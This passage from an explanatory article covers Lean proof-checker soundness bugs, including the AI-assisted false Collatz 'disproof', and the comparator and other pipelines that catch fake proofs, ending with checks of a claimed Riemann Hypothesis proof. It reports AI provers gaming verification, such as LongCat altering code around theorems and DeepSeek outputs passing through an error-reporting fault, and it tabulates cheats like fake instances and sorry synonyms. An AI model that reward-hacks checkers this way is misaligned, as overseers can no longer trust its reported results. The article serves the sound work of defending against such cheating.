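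The next bug was worse, and it came to light through the Collatz conjecture, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. A Collatz sequence can start with any positive whole number. If a number is even, the next one is half of it, and if it is odd, the next one is three times it plus 1. The conjecture is that every such sequence eventually reaches 1. For example, the sequence from 6 is 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

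On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry` and passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, the main external checker. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of `False` and reported it to Lean's developers. De Moura traces the fault to the kernel's handling of nested inductive types, in an account that skybrian excerpts in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

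An *inductive type* is one that an author defines by listing every way of building its elements. A natural number, for instance, is either zero or the successor of another natural number. The type is *nested* if the definition places it inside some other type, as in this harmless example:

```lean
structure Box (α : Type) (label : String) where
  content : α

inductive Chain where
  | stop : Chain
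  | link : Box Chain "red" → Chain
```

A `Chain` is either `stop` or a link, and a link holds a red box with another chain inside. The kernel has to derive the rule for proofs by induction on chains, and the box around the inner chain complicates this. The kernel therefore makes a temporary copy of `Box` whose content is always a `Chain`, and checks the copy together with `Chain`.

The label causes the trouble. `Box` has one field, `content`, which doesn't use the label (programmers call such a parameter *phantom*), so the label disappears from the copy. The kernel checked the copy, not `"red"`, so it never confirmed that the label was a string.

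Typing `Box Chain 7` produces an error, because the elaborator does check the label. But a metaprogram can bypass the elaborator and send a definition directly to the kernel, which would have accepted the 7. A carefully chosen expression in place of the 7 could make the kernel accept a proof of `False`.

### Why the other checkers missed it

Nanoda, an independent kernel for Lean that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, did check the position that Lean's kernel skipped. But the week-old version had an unrelated bug in how it checked *projections*, the expressions that take one field out of a structure, such as `n.split` in the Goldbach file. It didn't verify the name of the structure type given in a projection. Kumar's proof had an expression in the skipped position that the old nanoda checked and wrongly accepted.

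Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof. Lean4lean would have accepted it, because its handling of inductive types is ported from the official kernel and had the same gap.

The comparator alone did not stop the bug, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*. Writing Hanson's fake number out as text destroyed it, but a misplaced argument is an ordinary expression in the wrong place, so it survives unchanged. Lean's kernel then reads it in a new process, without any metaprogram, and makes the same mistake.

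The developers had a fix ready one hour after the report, and Joachim Breitner reviewed and improved it. The kernel now checks the arguments it used to skip. Lean 4.32.2 came out with the fix on the day of Gopinathan's report, along with advice to update nanoda. The public vulnerability record, VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026), rates the severity at 6.8 out of 10 and lists all versions before 4.32.2 as affected.

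More repairs followed within weeks. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists fixes for five soundness faults, including those behind Hulin's and Kumar's proofs, and a change to address a possible sixth. Only two of the five, the Collatz bug and a fault in how the kernel recognises propositions, affected users of the comparator.

That test matters because Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as equal, so it generally forbids extracting data from them. Otherwise someone could prove "there is a natural number" once with 0 and once with 1, extract the number from each proof, and conclude that 0 = 1. The kernel could fail to recognise a proposition if the author wrote its universe level in a roundabout way, which presumably made a similar contradiction possible.

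Inductive types kept causing problems. One of the August fixes blocks names that clash with the temporary copies the kernel makes of types like `Box`. Eleven days later, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* reported a fix for another gap. A new type could appear in its own definition with the wrong arguments, in a place the kernel didn't check.

### Searching for bugs with AI

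In March 2026 Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for proofs of `False` in several checkers. It found seven in Rocq, two in nanoda and one in lean4lean, but none in Lean's official kernel. These counts don't fairly rank the checkers, because the model had better expert tips for Rocq than for Lean.

The clean result for Lean's kernel is also weak evidence of how many bugs it contained. If VulnCheck's list of affected versions is right, the Collatz bug was already there in March, and the search missed it. Four months later, people working with AI had found two ways to make the same kernel accept a proof of `False`.

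De Moura's postmortem discusses why the Lean and nanoda bugs behind Kumar's proof came to light so close together. Kumar believes it was chance, but he can't rule out that his model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner hypothesizes that models strong enough to find the bug had recently become available. If so, other people with access to the same models could have found it too, including people with no intention of reporting it.

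People found all these faults while looking for them or reviewing code, and Kumar seems to have done the same. According to one formal-methods researcher, he found the bug and then cheekily used it to publicise his company. In none of the cases above did a prover that was asked for an ordinary proof submit a kernel exploit unprompted. LongCat altered the code around its theorems, and DeepSeek's model ran into a fault in how Lean reports errors.

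The distinction may not last, because both activities draw on the same ability. A model that can find a kernel bug on request could also find one while being trained to get proofs accepted. Stérin, Hulin and Trail of Bits knew they had found bugs, which someone could then fix, but a bug that a prover finds in training may go unnoticed, as LongCat's tricks did at first.

### More kernels?

De Moura concludes from the Collatz case that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed two different bugs in two programs, one of which had already been fixed. The organisation that develops Lean has promised to invest in more independent kernels and in more testing and hardening. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual reasoning, that programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages and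 a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

This argument is convincing for accidental errors. If two unrelated checkers each let through one faulty proof in 1,000, both would let through about one in a million. But someone who wants a false proof accepted will look for a bug in each checker and try to build a proof that exploits both. Getting past the second checker therefore requires another search and some ingenuity. The Collatz bug made it easier than usual to combine two bugs. Lean's kernel ignored whatever was in the unchecked position, so an attacker could fill it with an expression chosen to exploit the other checker's bug.

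An additional checker also has to be independent of the others. Lean4lean would not have counted as a third independent check on the Collatz proof, because the relevant part of lean4lean came from the program it was meant to check.

### A smaller kernel?

Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, questions whether so much should be in the kernel. In *Why not just use Lean?*, Paulson (2026) describes the older design he prefers, which Robin Milner introduced about fifty years ago in a system called LCF. This design has a data type for theorems, and the only functions that can produce a theorem are the basic rules of the logic. One such function takes the theorem "p implies q" and the theorem "p", and returns the theorem "q". Every tactic has to call these functions to produce a theorem, so, as in Lean, a bug in a tactic can't produce a false one.

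Such a system never needs to store a proof term. Paulson thinks it is "nuts" to use tens of megabytes to store terms that Lean treats as interchangeable.

He returned to the subject after the Collatz news in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic. He wrote that he wasn't gloating, since Isabelle has had soundness bugs too and may have another tomorrow. He objects to the design of Lean's kernel, which has the rules for inductive types built in, so a mistake there can let a false theorem through. HOL Light, a prover in the LCF tradition, has a kernel of about 500 lines. It builds inductive types and recursive functions from simpler ingredients outside the kernel, and each step still has to go through the basic rules, so a mistake in its treatment of something like `Chain` would normally make the construction fail.

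Many of the 2026 bugs involved inductive types, which supports him on this point. His case against proof terms is weaker when a proof may come from a hostile source. John Harrison's 2015 slides *HOL Light* contrast the LCF approach with Nicolaas de Bruijn's, in which the prover writes out a proof for a simple, separate program to check. Lean's proof terms make this possible. The comparator exports them, and nanoda checks them. A system that doesn't keep proof terms has nothing comparable to give an outsider to check.

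Paulson also says that the barriers in ML, the programming language created for LCF, make cheating impossible, but this holds only if all code running in the same process respects them. Böving suspects that someone could trick Rocq's kernel by tampering with objects in memory, much as Hanson did with Lean's. Rocq's kernel is written in OCaml, a dialect of ML, so an LCF-style kernel written in OCaml would presumably be exposed to the same attack.

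The two designs can be combined to some extent. Breitner has begun a project to translate Lean's inductive types into simpler ones, which would let a kernel with a simpler logic recheck the result. If it succeeds, users could keep Lean's convenient definitions without trusting the complicated rules behind them.

### A kernel that is proved correct?

A third proposal is to verify the checker itself by proving that the program accepts a proof only if the rules of the logic allow it. Harrison mentions in his slides that researchers had already done this, down to the machine code, for versions of HOL Light and of Milawa, a simplified relative of the prover ACL2. Kumar helped write Candle, a verified checker that his company uses.

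For Lean, Mario Carneiro and others are working on a proof that lean4lean is correct. A finished proof would have had to account for the label in `Box Chain "red"`, because nobody can prove that a program enforces a rule if it skips the check. But the Collatz bug was in lean4lean's handling of nested inductive types, which is among the last parts still to be verified.

Verification also needs a precise account of Lean's rules that is independent of the kernel's behaviour, and that account is still incomplete for inductive types. The correctness proof for lean4lean is itself written in Lean, so people will have to rely on another checker to accept it. This is a much smaller concern than an unverified kernel that checks everyone's proofs, because experts can examine one proof at length and run it through every available checker.

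### A bet on the outcome

Two people who work on formal verification have bet $256 on whether, within a year, someone will publish a flawed AI-generated Lean proof, say of a significant result, that passes the comparator and fools experts. For the proof to count, at least two experienced Lean programmers must have examined and discussed it, and the flaw must have taken at least 48 hours to find. The flaw can be an exploit of Lean or a subtle error in the formal statement.

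The researcher betting on yes expects AI companies to do a growing share of their training on formal proof, and expects this to lead to cheating, as training has elsewhere. OpenAI has reported soundness bugs to Lean's developers, and the researcher is unsure whether people at the company searched for all of them or whether some were discovered through reward hacking.

His opponent, who writes metaprograms for a living, also expects more soundness bugs and expects AI systems to exploit them. He is betting on no because such exploits tend to fail when someone inspects them. The false Collatz proof got past the kernel, but if someone prints its malformed definition as ordinary Lean source and compiles it again, the elaborator reports an error, as it does with `Box Chain 7`. A program can repeat this test on every definition in a huge file. Investigators can also work from the comparator's exported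 text, which contains no code that could attack them.

These are good reasons to expect experts to expose a kernel exploit quickly once they suspect one. They help much less with misformalisation, the other way of winning the bet, as he half admits when he calls his own analysis of it light. A well-formed but wrong definition will survive printing, recompiling and every kernel, however small or thoroughly verified.

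## How can an acceptance pipeline catch these proofs?

Anyone who receives more Lean proofs than people can read needs an automatic way to decide which to accept. Lean's reference manual describes four levels of checking. From weakest to strongest, they are compiling the proof cleanly, checking its list of axioms, running it through the kernel again with lean4checker, and using the comparator.

### A clean compile and the axiom list

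A clean compile, with no errors or warnings, shows that the theorem's statement is well-formed and that the kernel accepted a proof of it. This rules out a failed tactic, a `sorry` in the theorem's own proof and unintentional bugs in tactics. Lean's developers consider this check enough for everyday work. The pipeline has to treat warnings as failures, because Lean only gives a warning for `sorry` and `#exit`.

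Lean interprets the statement using whatever notation, instances and axioms the file and its imports contain. A requester who stops at this level must therefore trust the people or AI systems that wrote all that code to be honest and to have finished their own proofs.

Running `#print axioms` and accepting only the three standard axioms removes the need for part of that trust, because it exposes an unfinished lemma anywhere in the imports and any added axiom. The authors still have to be honest, because a metaprogram can change what `#print axioms` does, as Niels Voss pointed out in *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025), a discussion on the Lean users' forum. Mario Carneiro thought that the code behind the command was correct, as long as the kernel had approved everything in the environment it examines.

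### lean4checker

lean4checker tests whether the kernel approved everything. When Lean compiles a file, it saves the resulting definitions and proofs in an `.olean` file. lean4checker reads that file and runs its contents through the kernel again. With the option `--fresh`, it does the same for everything the file imports.

This catches theorems that a metaprogram added to the environment without checking them, and proofs that relied on `debug.skipKernelTC`, a setting that makes Lean skip the kernel. Rute thought a model that discovered this setting during training would quickly come to rely on it. Lean's developers recommend running lean4checker automatically whenever a project changes, partly to deter simple attacks.

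lean4checker trusts the `.olean` file to be well formed, which leaves room for malformed objects like Hanson's fake number. It also runs after the user has built the submission, and building a Lean file means running any program it contains. If such a program has tampered with the computer, no later check on that computer means much.

An AI prover can get past these three checks with a simpler trick, because none of them compares the theorem it proved with the one the requester wanted. In Rute's example, a local instance makes `+` mean multiplication, so Lean accepts `1 + 0 = 0`. This passes all three checks, as does the fake divisibility in Putnam B3. lean4checker also accepts a file that doesn't contain the theorem, since, as Carneiro put it, a well-formed `.olean` file could just be empty.

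In May 2025 Rute proposed that Lean adopt an official tool to compare a submission with a reference statement. The comparator was available by the end of that year.

### One run of the comparator

The requester writes the reference statement in a file called `Challenge.lean`, with `sorry` as its proof, and saves the untrusted submission as `Solution.lean`. For Putnam problem B3, the comparator's settings would be

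```json
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["putnam_2025_b3"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
  "enable_nanoda": true
}
```

According to Lean's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation, a run then goes as follows:

1. The comparator builds the challenge in a *sandbox*, which lets a program read the computer's files but write almost nowhere outside the project's build folder.
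2. A program called lean4export writes the compiled challenge out as text.
3. The comparator builds and exports the solution in the same way. Any metaprogram in the solution runs inside the sandbox, when the comparator has already exported the challenge.
4. The comparator checks that the theorem has the same statement in both exports, and that every definition the statement uses is the same too.
5. It searches the proof for axioms, including those that the proof's lemmas use, and rejects any that the requester hasn't permitted.
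6. It sends the exported solution through Lean's kernel and, if the requester has asked for it, through nanoda as well.

The exported text is inert, so nothing in it can interfere with the later steps.

The short proof of B3 with the fake instance builds without errors but fails at step 4, where the comparator finds `fake` in place of the library's divisibility. The later steps would not have caught it, because the proof uses only permitted axioms and is valid for the statement it proves. Step 4 also catches a hypothesis brought in by `variable` and the altered definition of `year`.

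A legitimate proof can still define a new instance for a helper lemma, because only the declarations in the target statement have to match.

A solver might try to cite the challenge's own unfinished theorem, which Carneiro worried about when Rute proposed using `sorry` in the reference. A proof that cited that theorem would depend on `sorryAx` and fail in step 5.

### What the comparator takes for granted

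The comparator's verdict depends on Lean's logic, at least one correct kernel, the sandbox, and the comparator's own code for exporting and comparing. The second kernel helps because bugs like the Collatz one survive the export. The requester must also trust everything the challenge imports.

The requester must also not have compiled the solution before, since a program in it could have rewritten the challenge to make it easier. In *Does anyone use Comparator?* (Rute, 2025), Boris Alexeev objected that he often works on parts of a solution for a long time and has probably compiled it already. Chris Henson suggested deleting the build folder or starting from a fresh copy of the project. If something has altered `Challenge.lean` itself, only a fresh copy from a safe source helps.

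In December 2025, Rute thought attacks of this kind were beyond the AI systems of the time. He recommended using the comparator even when someone writes the challenge file afterwards, because it gives readers a short statement to inspect. After the exploits of 2026, it seems wiser to follow the rule for any proof by an AI system, especially as doing so takes little effort.

A requester who doesn't trust the sandbox can build the solution on another computer and copy the compiled files to the one that runs the comparator. The comparator won't rebuild them, so the solution's programs never run on that computer.

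### Would it have caught the `apply?` fault?

Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the comparator an important step towards trustworthy evaluation. But they say it doesn't address problems such as the `apply?` fault, which let unfinished proofs from DeepSeek's prover pass as complete, because the fault "operated below the tactic layer".

But according to their own appendix, Lean hit a universe error and stopped before adding the theorem to the environment, so the compiled solution contains no theorem called `putnam_2005_a4`. The comparator exports theorems by name, as a log in Rute's December discussion shows, so it would find nothing to compare with the challenge and the run would fail. If Lean had added the theorem, its hidden `sorry` would have appeared as `sorryAx` and failed the axiom check.

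This conclusion comes from the comparator's documented steps, not from a run on DeepSeek's proofs. The closest experiment used Rob Lewis's homework grader, which reported the theorem missing under Lean 4.9.0. The grader's current version, described in *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder*, uses the comparator to confirm its verdicts.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues would be right in a narrower sense, because the comparator doesn't correct Lean's messages. A team that rewards its model based only on those messages remains exposed to such faults.

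### SafeVerify

GasStationManager's tool SafeVerify makes a similar comparison. According to its documentation, *SafeVerify*, the user compiles the reference and the submission, and the tool runs both through the kernel again. It then checks that each declaration in the reference has a match in the submission with the same name, kind (such as theorem or definition) and type. SafeVerify also compares the bodies of finished definitions and permits only the three standard axioms.

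SafeVerify would therefore reject the fake divisibility and the missing theorem, but it is weaker than the comparator in other ways. It reads compiled files directly into memory, which is how Hanson's proof got through, and it doesn't recheck imports. Carneiro pointed out that someone who submits two files could put an unchecked theorem in one and import it into the other. GasStationManager replied that SafeVerify was serving a website that accepts only a single file and adds it to a fixed Lean installation. Skipping the import check is reasonable in that setting.

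The tools also differ when the solver has to supply a definition. Suppose the reference contains

```lean
def price (n : Nat) : Nat := sorry
def total (n : Nat) : Nat := price n + 5
```

and the requester wants the solver to write `price`. SafeVerify lets a submission change any definition that depends on `sorry`. That includes `total`, so a solver could drop the 5. The comparator instead asks the requester to list the definitions that the solver may fill in.

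SafeVerify has the advantage of working with some old versions of Lean. It has a version for Lean 4.9.0 that can check DeepSeek's published miniF2F solutions, and others for solutions by Kimina and by ByteDance's Seed-Prover. PutnamBench has used it to verify some submissions on its leaderboard.

### Comparing syntax trees

Meituan's syntax-tree comparison works at an earlier stage. According to *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, a proof must pass both this comparison and compilation to enter the training data. The team also runs the comparison on sketches, so it can catch a changed theorem before the prover tries to prove the helper lemmas.

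However, a syntax tree records what the author wrote, not how Lean interprets it. In B3, the theorem's syntax tree is the same with or without the fake instance. The check therefore has to forbid suspicious code around the theorem, and its designers must anticipate every construction that could change the theorem's meaning. They must also keep a separate parser compatible with Lean, whose users can add new syntax. The comparator avoids this work by having Lean interpret both files and comparing the results.

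A syntax-tree check is still useful as a fast filter in training, where it can discard obvious cheats before a slower check runs.

### Searching for forbidden words

Searching a file for banned words is simpler still. In *zero-trust AI benchmark*, Hatfield (2026) announced a test of AI systems on 297 unsolved conjectures from Google DeepMind's collection. The checks treated warnings as errors, banned nineteen words such as `sorry`, `admit` and `native_decide`, and inspected the axiom list. Other Lean users replied that a file could pass all these checks without proving the theorem. Hatfield agreed that the checks didn't cover redefinitions and decided to add the comparator.

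Banning keywords cannot catch every fake proof. Rute's fake addition contains only ordinary words such as `instance` and `theorem`, which no grader can ban. Even `sorry` is hard to exclude by name. Lean's tactic `stop`, for example, abandons the rest of a proof and fills the gap with `sorry`. Rute remarked that AI developers are sometimes surprised to learn that `sorry` has synonyms. A metaprogram can also build the name `sorryAx` from `"sor"` and `"ryAx"`, which a search for `sorry` would miss.

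The search also rejects honest proofs. Take a harmless comment:

```lean
/-- Every continuous map from the disc to itself admits a fixed point. -/
```

It contains the string `admit`. A search for whole words would let it through, but would still reject a file with "no sorry needed" in a comment.

Text searches are useful for checking software. SafeVerify's documentation suggests scanning the source for `implemented_by`, because it is hard to detect in the compiled file.

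### Cheats and the checks that catch them

The table shows what each check catches when used alone, assuming that a clean compile has no warnings and that the requester permits only the three standard axioms.

| Cheat | Clean compile | `#print axioms` | lean4checker | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sorry` in the theorem's own proof | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| `sorry` in an imported lemma | No | Yes | No | Yes |
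| Added axiom | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| `native_decide` | No | Yes | Can't check it | Yes |
| Added hypothesis | No | No | No | Yes |
| Fake instance, changed notation or altered definition | No | No | No | Yes |
| `#exit` before the theorem | Yes | Only from another file | No | Yes |
| Theorem missing because of the `apply?` fault | No | Usually | No | Yes |
| `unsafe def` in place of `theorem` | No | No | No | Yes |
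| Theorem added without a kernel check | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Malformed object in memory | No | No | No | Yes |
| Kernel bug that survives the export | No | No | No | Only if nanoda rejects the proof |
| Different compiled code (`implemented_by`) | No | No | No | No |
| Question restated as the answer | No | No | No | No |
| Faulty reference statement | No | No | No | No |

The comparator catches an added hypothesis or an altered definition only because it compares the proof with a reference, the challenge file. Someone who downloads a finished proof from the internet has no such file, so they must first write one or carefully read one that somebody else wrote.

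For problems in which the solver has to supply an answer, Lean's developers require a further check, possibly by a person.

### Running the checks in practice

At first, few people used the comparator. When Rute asked in December 2025, Alexeev said that he checked his Erdős proofs by hand or with his own script, which was "definitely easily exploitable". Thomas Zhu said that the Seed-Prover team hadn't used the comparator or SafeVerify either.

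The comparator was awkward to set up because the original sandbox needed Linux and the exporter had to match the project's version of Lean exactly. Hanson, who later wrote the fake-number exploit, had to go back to an older version before his first run worked. The comparator could also reject a valid proof. Gross (2025), in *comparator*, reported an error about a missing definition of equality when `Quot.sound` was involved. Henrik Böving, one of the tool's developers, suspected the code that replays proofs and thought the error affected only very small files. After a rejection, it is therefore worth checking the error message before accusing a model of cheating.

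Recent versions of Lean include the comparator, the exporter and nanoda, so the user only has to install a sandbox program.

A pipeline needs a current version of Lean, since old ones have known kernel bugs. It also needs a fixed version of Mathlib, because a change to the library can change a statement or stop it from compiling. ProofNet has an exercise about perfect sets, which are closed sets with no isolated points. The original version writes out the definition because Mathlib didn't have one, and a later version uses Mathlib's `Perfect`. Mathematicians would treat the two as the same, but Lean needs a proof that they are equivalent, so the comparator would reject a proof of one version submitted for the other.

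A benchmark can meet both needs by fixing the versions for each round of tests, then updating them between rounds and reviewing the statements again. It should also publish the versions it used. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list several competing versions of miniF2F and complain that papers often don't specify which one they used.

Anyone who reports a score should also **publish the proofs** so that outsiders can check them. Lean users found DeepSeek's faulty proofs because the company had published them, and anyone can rerun published proofs when a better checker appears. Those reporting the score should also publish the exact reference statement and settings, which others need to repeat the comparison.

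A developer should use the same strict check in training and evaluation. A looser check in training can reward cheats that the evaluation will reject, as happened with LongCat, and fake solutions can inflate the published score if the evaluation check is looser.

For its benchmark results, the Seed-Prover team checked for errors, `sorry` warnings and unusual axioms. For final submissions, it also compared the theorem's type with the original. According to Zhu, this comparison wrongly rejected a few proofs, for example when someone had added `open Classical` above the theorem. That command can change which instance Lean chooses for a yes-or-no test in the statement, which makes the statement formally different even though a mathematician would see no change. The team inspected those cases by hand. In training, it would be simpler to give the model a fixed header and not let it add commands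 there.

The usual objection to strict checking is that it is slow. In Rute's discussion, Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda, argued that replaying a whole environment suits high-profile results but not a training loop. Axiom Math's *comparator*, the documentation for an online version of the tool, gives a time of 6.4 seconds for a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 with Mathlib imported, of which the comparator used 5.3 seconds.

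At that rate, the 3,200 attempts in the earlier training-round example would take almost five hours on one machine, or about three minutes on a hundred. The total time would be lower if the trainer ran the comparator only on proofs that had already compiled, since most attempts at hard problems fail. Long proofs would take longer to check than a proof of 2 + 2 = 4.

Checking proofs with a second kernel takes little extra time or memory. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*, a page of test results, reports that nanoda checked all of Mathlib in 16 minutes using four threads and 5.9 GB of memory. Nanoda also rejected all 97 test files that a correct checker should reject and accepted 148 of the 150 that it should accept. The test setup counts a crash as a rejection, but a crash doesn't let a false proof through.

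### How Lean's leaderboard does it

Lean's developers apply most of this advice in a public benchmark of hard formalisation problems. According to Lean's documentation for the benchmark, a solution counts on the Lean leaderboard if it is correct and passes the comparator, even if its code is unreadable.

Each problem has its own folder. The solver may edit `Submission.lean` and add helper files, but must not change `Challenge.lean`, `Solution.lean` or the settings. `Solution.lean` restates the problem and takes its proof from the submission, so the solver cannot reword the theorem.

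A submission could still contain a non-local fake instance. `Solution.lean` imports the submission, so the fake instance could change the meaning of the theorem in `Solution.lean`. `Challenge.lean` doesn't import the submission, so its theorem keeps the right meaning. The two statements would then differ, and the comparator would reject the solution.

Every accepted proof must pass both Lean's kernel and nanoda. The benchmark supports two versions of Lean, each with fixed versions of its libraries, and records which one it used for each result. Solvers can use Mathlib and a few other approved libraries, and their submissions must include any other code they need.

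The benchmark is less strict about publication. It recommends that solvers allow the release of their accepted code after two months, but they can keep code from a private project secret. When they do, outsiders have to trust the leaderboard's own run and can't recheck the proof if someone later finds a bug that affected both kernels.

### When the reference is wrong

None of these checks detects a faulty reference statement. The FormalMath problem with contradictory hypotheses would pass every step, including nanoda.

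Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend turning off `autoImplicit`, a setting that lets Lean treat an undeclared name as a new variable. If someone declares a variable `count` but misspells it as `cout` in a hypothesis, Lean may accept both names, and the hypothesis then puts no condition on `count`. With the setting off, the misspelling causes an error.

People review new problems before they enter Lean's benchmark. An automatic test also confirms that every statement compiles under both supported versions of Lean, but not that it means the same thing in both. If a definition changed between versions, solvers could get two different problems under one name.

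A problem can also be mislabeled. The one reported success on Hatfield's benchmark was a 178-second solution by Google's Gemini 3 Flash to Problem 24 from the mathematician Ben Green's list of open problems. Paul Lezeau read the statement and found that it was a trivial upper bound already known in the literature, not Green's problem. Someone had marked it as open research, and Hatfield withdrew the claim. The comparator would not have caught this error, because Gemini had proved exactly the theorem in the file.

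## How was the computer proof of the Riemann Hypothesis checked?

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. He published a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean code in 175,187 files, but no conventional paper. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to read all the code.

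The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct, in a joint statement that Mint (2026) quotes. Nobody could have read the proof by then. The communities' confidence came from running the proof through several programs and reading a very short formal statement.

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard had published four questions on his blog to ask of any proof that someone claims to have verified in Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* lists them: Is the statement right? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a fault in Lean? In 2025, after Gauss produced its large proof of the prime number theorem, Rute had asked about the statement and about faults in Lean because the usual checks didn't settle either.

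### The statement

For a complex number s with real part greater than 1, the Riemann zeta function is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to every other complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. This gives essentially the best possible bound on the error in a standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number. Mathlib's version of the conjecture is

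```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

The hypotheses are that the zeta function is zero at s, that s isn't one of −2, −4, −6, …, and that s isn't 1. The conclusion is that the real part of s is 1/2. The 1/2 uses division of real numbers, so it doesn't round down to 0. The condition `s ≠ 1` is included because a function in Lean must have a value even at 1, where mathematicians leave the zeta function undefined. The condition makes no difference, because Mathlib's junk value there isn't zero.

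A reader also has to know that `riemannZeta` is the right function. Its definition in Mathlib is technical, but the library contains proofs that the function equals the infinite sum when the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function on the complex numbers other than 1 has both properties, by a standard theorem of complex analysis.

People wrote this statement well before Claude proved it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project that added the theory of these functions to Mathlib. The project also produced a proof of Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which implies, for example, that infinitely many primes end in 7. A badly wrong definition would probably have caused problems in that proof.

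On the day of the announcement, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was 98 or 99 percent certain of the proof but cautioned that people have to make sure a Lean proof is proving what they want it to, according to a press report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Two tools, the comparator and part of a newer checker called con-leche, addressed this by comparing Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement. Both confirmed that the two have the same meaning, so no fake instance or altered definition elsewhere in the code had changed what the theorem means.

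Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a detailed record of his own checks. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that he also tested whether the proof yields other statements that are equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. An equivalent statement can be much easier to read. To take a well-known example, Jeffrey Lagarias proved that the hypothesis is true exactly if, for every positive integer n, the sum of the divisors of n is at most

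H + eᴴ ln H, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28, and the bound is about 28.3. A reader can check the Lean version of this inequality without knowing anything about the zeta function. If someone derives the inequality from the Lean theorem, the Riemann Hypothesis follows by Lagarias's result, even if Mathlib's definition of the zeta function contains a mistake.

Alpöge's code has five main theorems, some of which go further than the original hypothesis. These include the generalised Riemann Hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function that mathematicians use to study primes in sequences such as 7, 17, 27 and so on. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) points out that the theorems don't cover the broader families of L-functions for which mathematicians have made similar conjectures.

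### Rebuilding the code

Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same file, according to Xataka. Sutherland's isolated rebuild at MIT was identical byte for byte. These matching results removed the suspicion that the proof worked only because of something on Alpöge's computer, such as a modified copy of Lean. The code's only direct dependency is Mathlib, and a Lean project specifies the exact versions of Lean and its libraries, so everyone could use the same versions.

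Repeating the build many times doesn't protect against a fault in Lean, because everyone ran the same compiler on the same files. If the code passed only because of a bug, it would pass on every machine.

Building the code also ran any metaprograms in it. The communities therefore checked an inert text export, as the comparator does, so that no code hidden in the 175,187 files could interfere with the check.

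### Ruling out a circular argument

Circular reasoning is a particular risk in a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* notes that mathematicians have proved many results that hold only if the hypothesis is true. A model drawing on this literature could use one of these results as if it were unconditional, and a reader might not notice for hundreds of pages.

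In Lean, the condition would have to appear as an axiom or in the theorem's statement. Sutherland found that all five main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. The comparison tools would have rejected a statement with an added hypothesis.

Helper lemmas can still assume the Riemann Hypothesis, since a proof by contradiction may legitimately explore the consequences of it or its negation. But the final theorem can't depend on any such assumption that the proof hasn't removed.

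### Five checkers

The remaining doubt was whether Lean had accepted something it should have rejected. Several separate programs checked the proof:

| Checker | Result | Relation to Lean's kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel | Accepted every file | The official version |
| lean4lean | Accepted every file, five of them on a second attempt | Derived from the official version |
| nanoda | Accepted the full export in 27 minutes 42 seconds | Written separately |
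| con-leche | Accepted the full export in 3 minutes 15 seconds | Written separately, with a correctness proof |
| con-ron | Accepted the proof | Has a correctness proof |

The five files that lean4lean didn't accept at first had reached a limit on the number of computation steps. They passed after Sutherland raised the limit. This isn't suspicious, because the limit only determines when the program stops, and raising it doesn't change the rules the program applies.

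Lean4lean's verdict adds less assurance than nanoda's. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented it as the first complete checker for Lean 4 apart from the official one, but the program's documentation, *Lean-for-Lean* (Reservoir), describes it as "not really an independent implementation".

Reports differ slightly on what the official kernel had checked. unwire.hk reports that all the files passed the kernel's recheck, while *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that Sutherland was still running the full export through the kernel on 22 November. Both can be true, because rechecking the compiled files is different from checking the export. Only a check of the export rules out malformed objects like Hanson's fake number. However, nanoda and con-leche had already accepted the export, so the unfinished run was not a serious gap.

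Understanding AI is nearly right to conclude that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers have unnoticed bugs at once. The Collatz "disproof" showed that this can happen with two checkers. However, a wrong proof could also pass checkers that have no bugs if Lean's logic itself were contradictory. The correctness proofs for con-leche and con-ron are relevant to this possibility.

### What does it mean for a checker to be proved correct?

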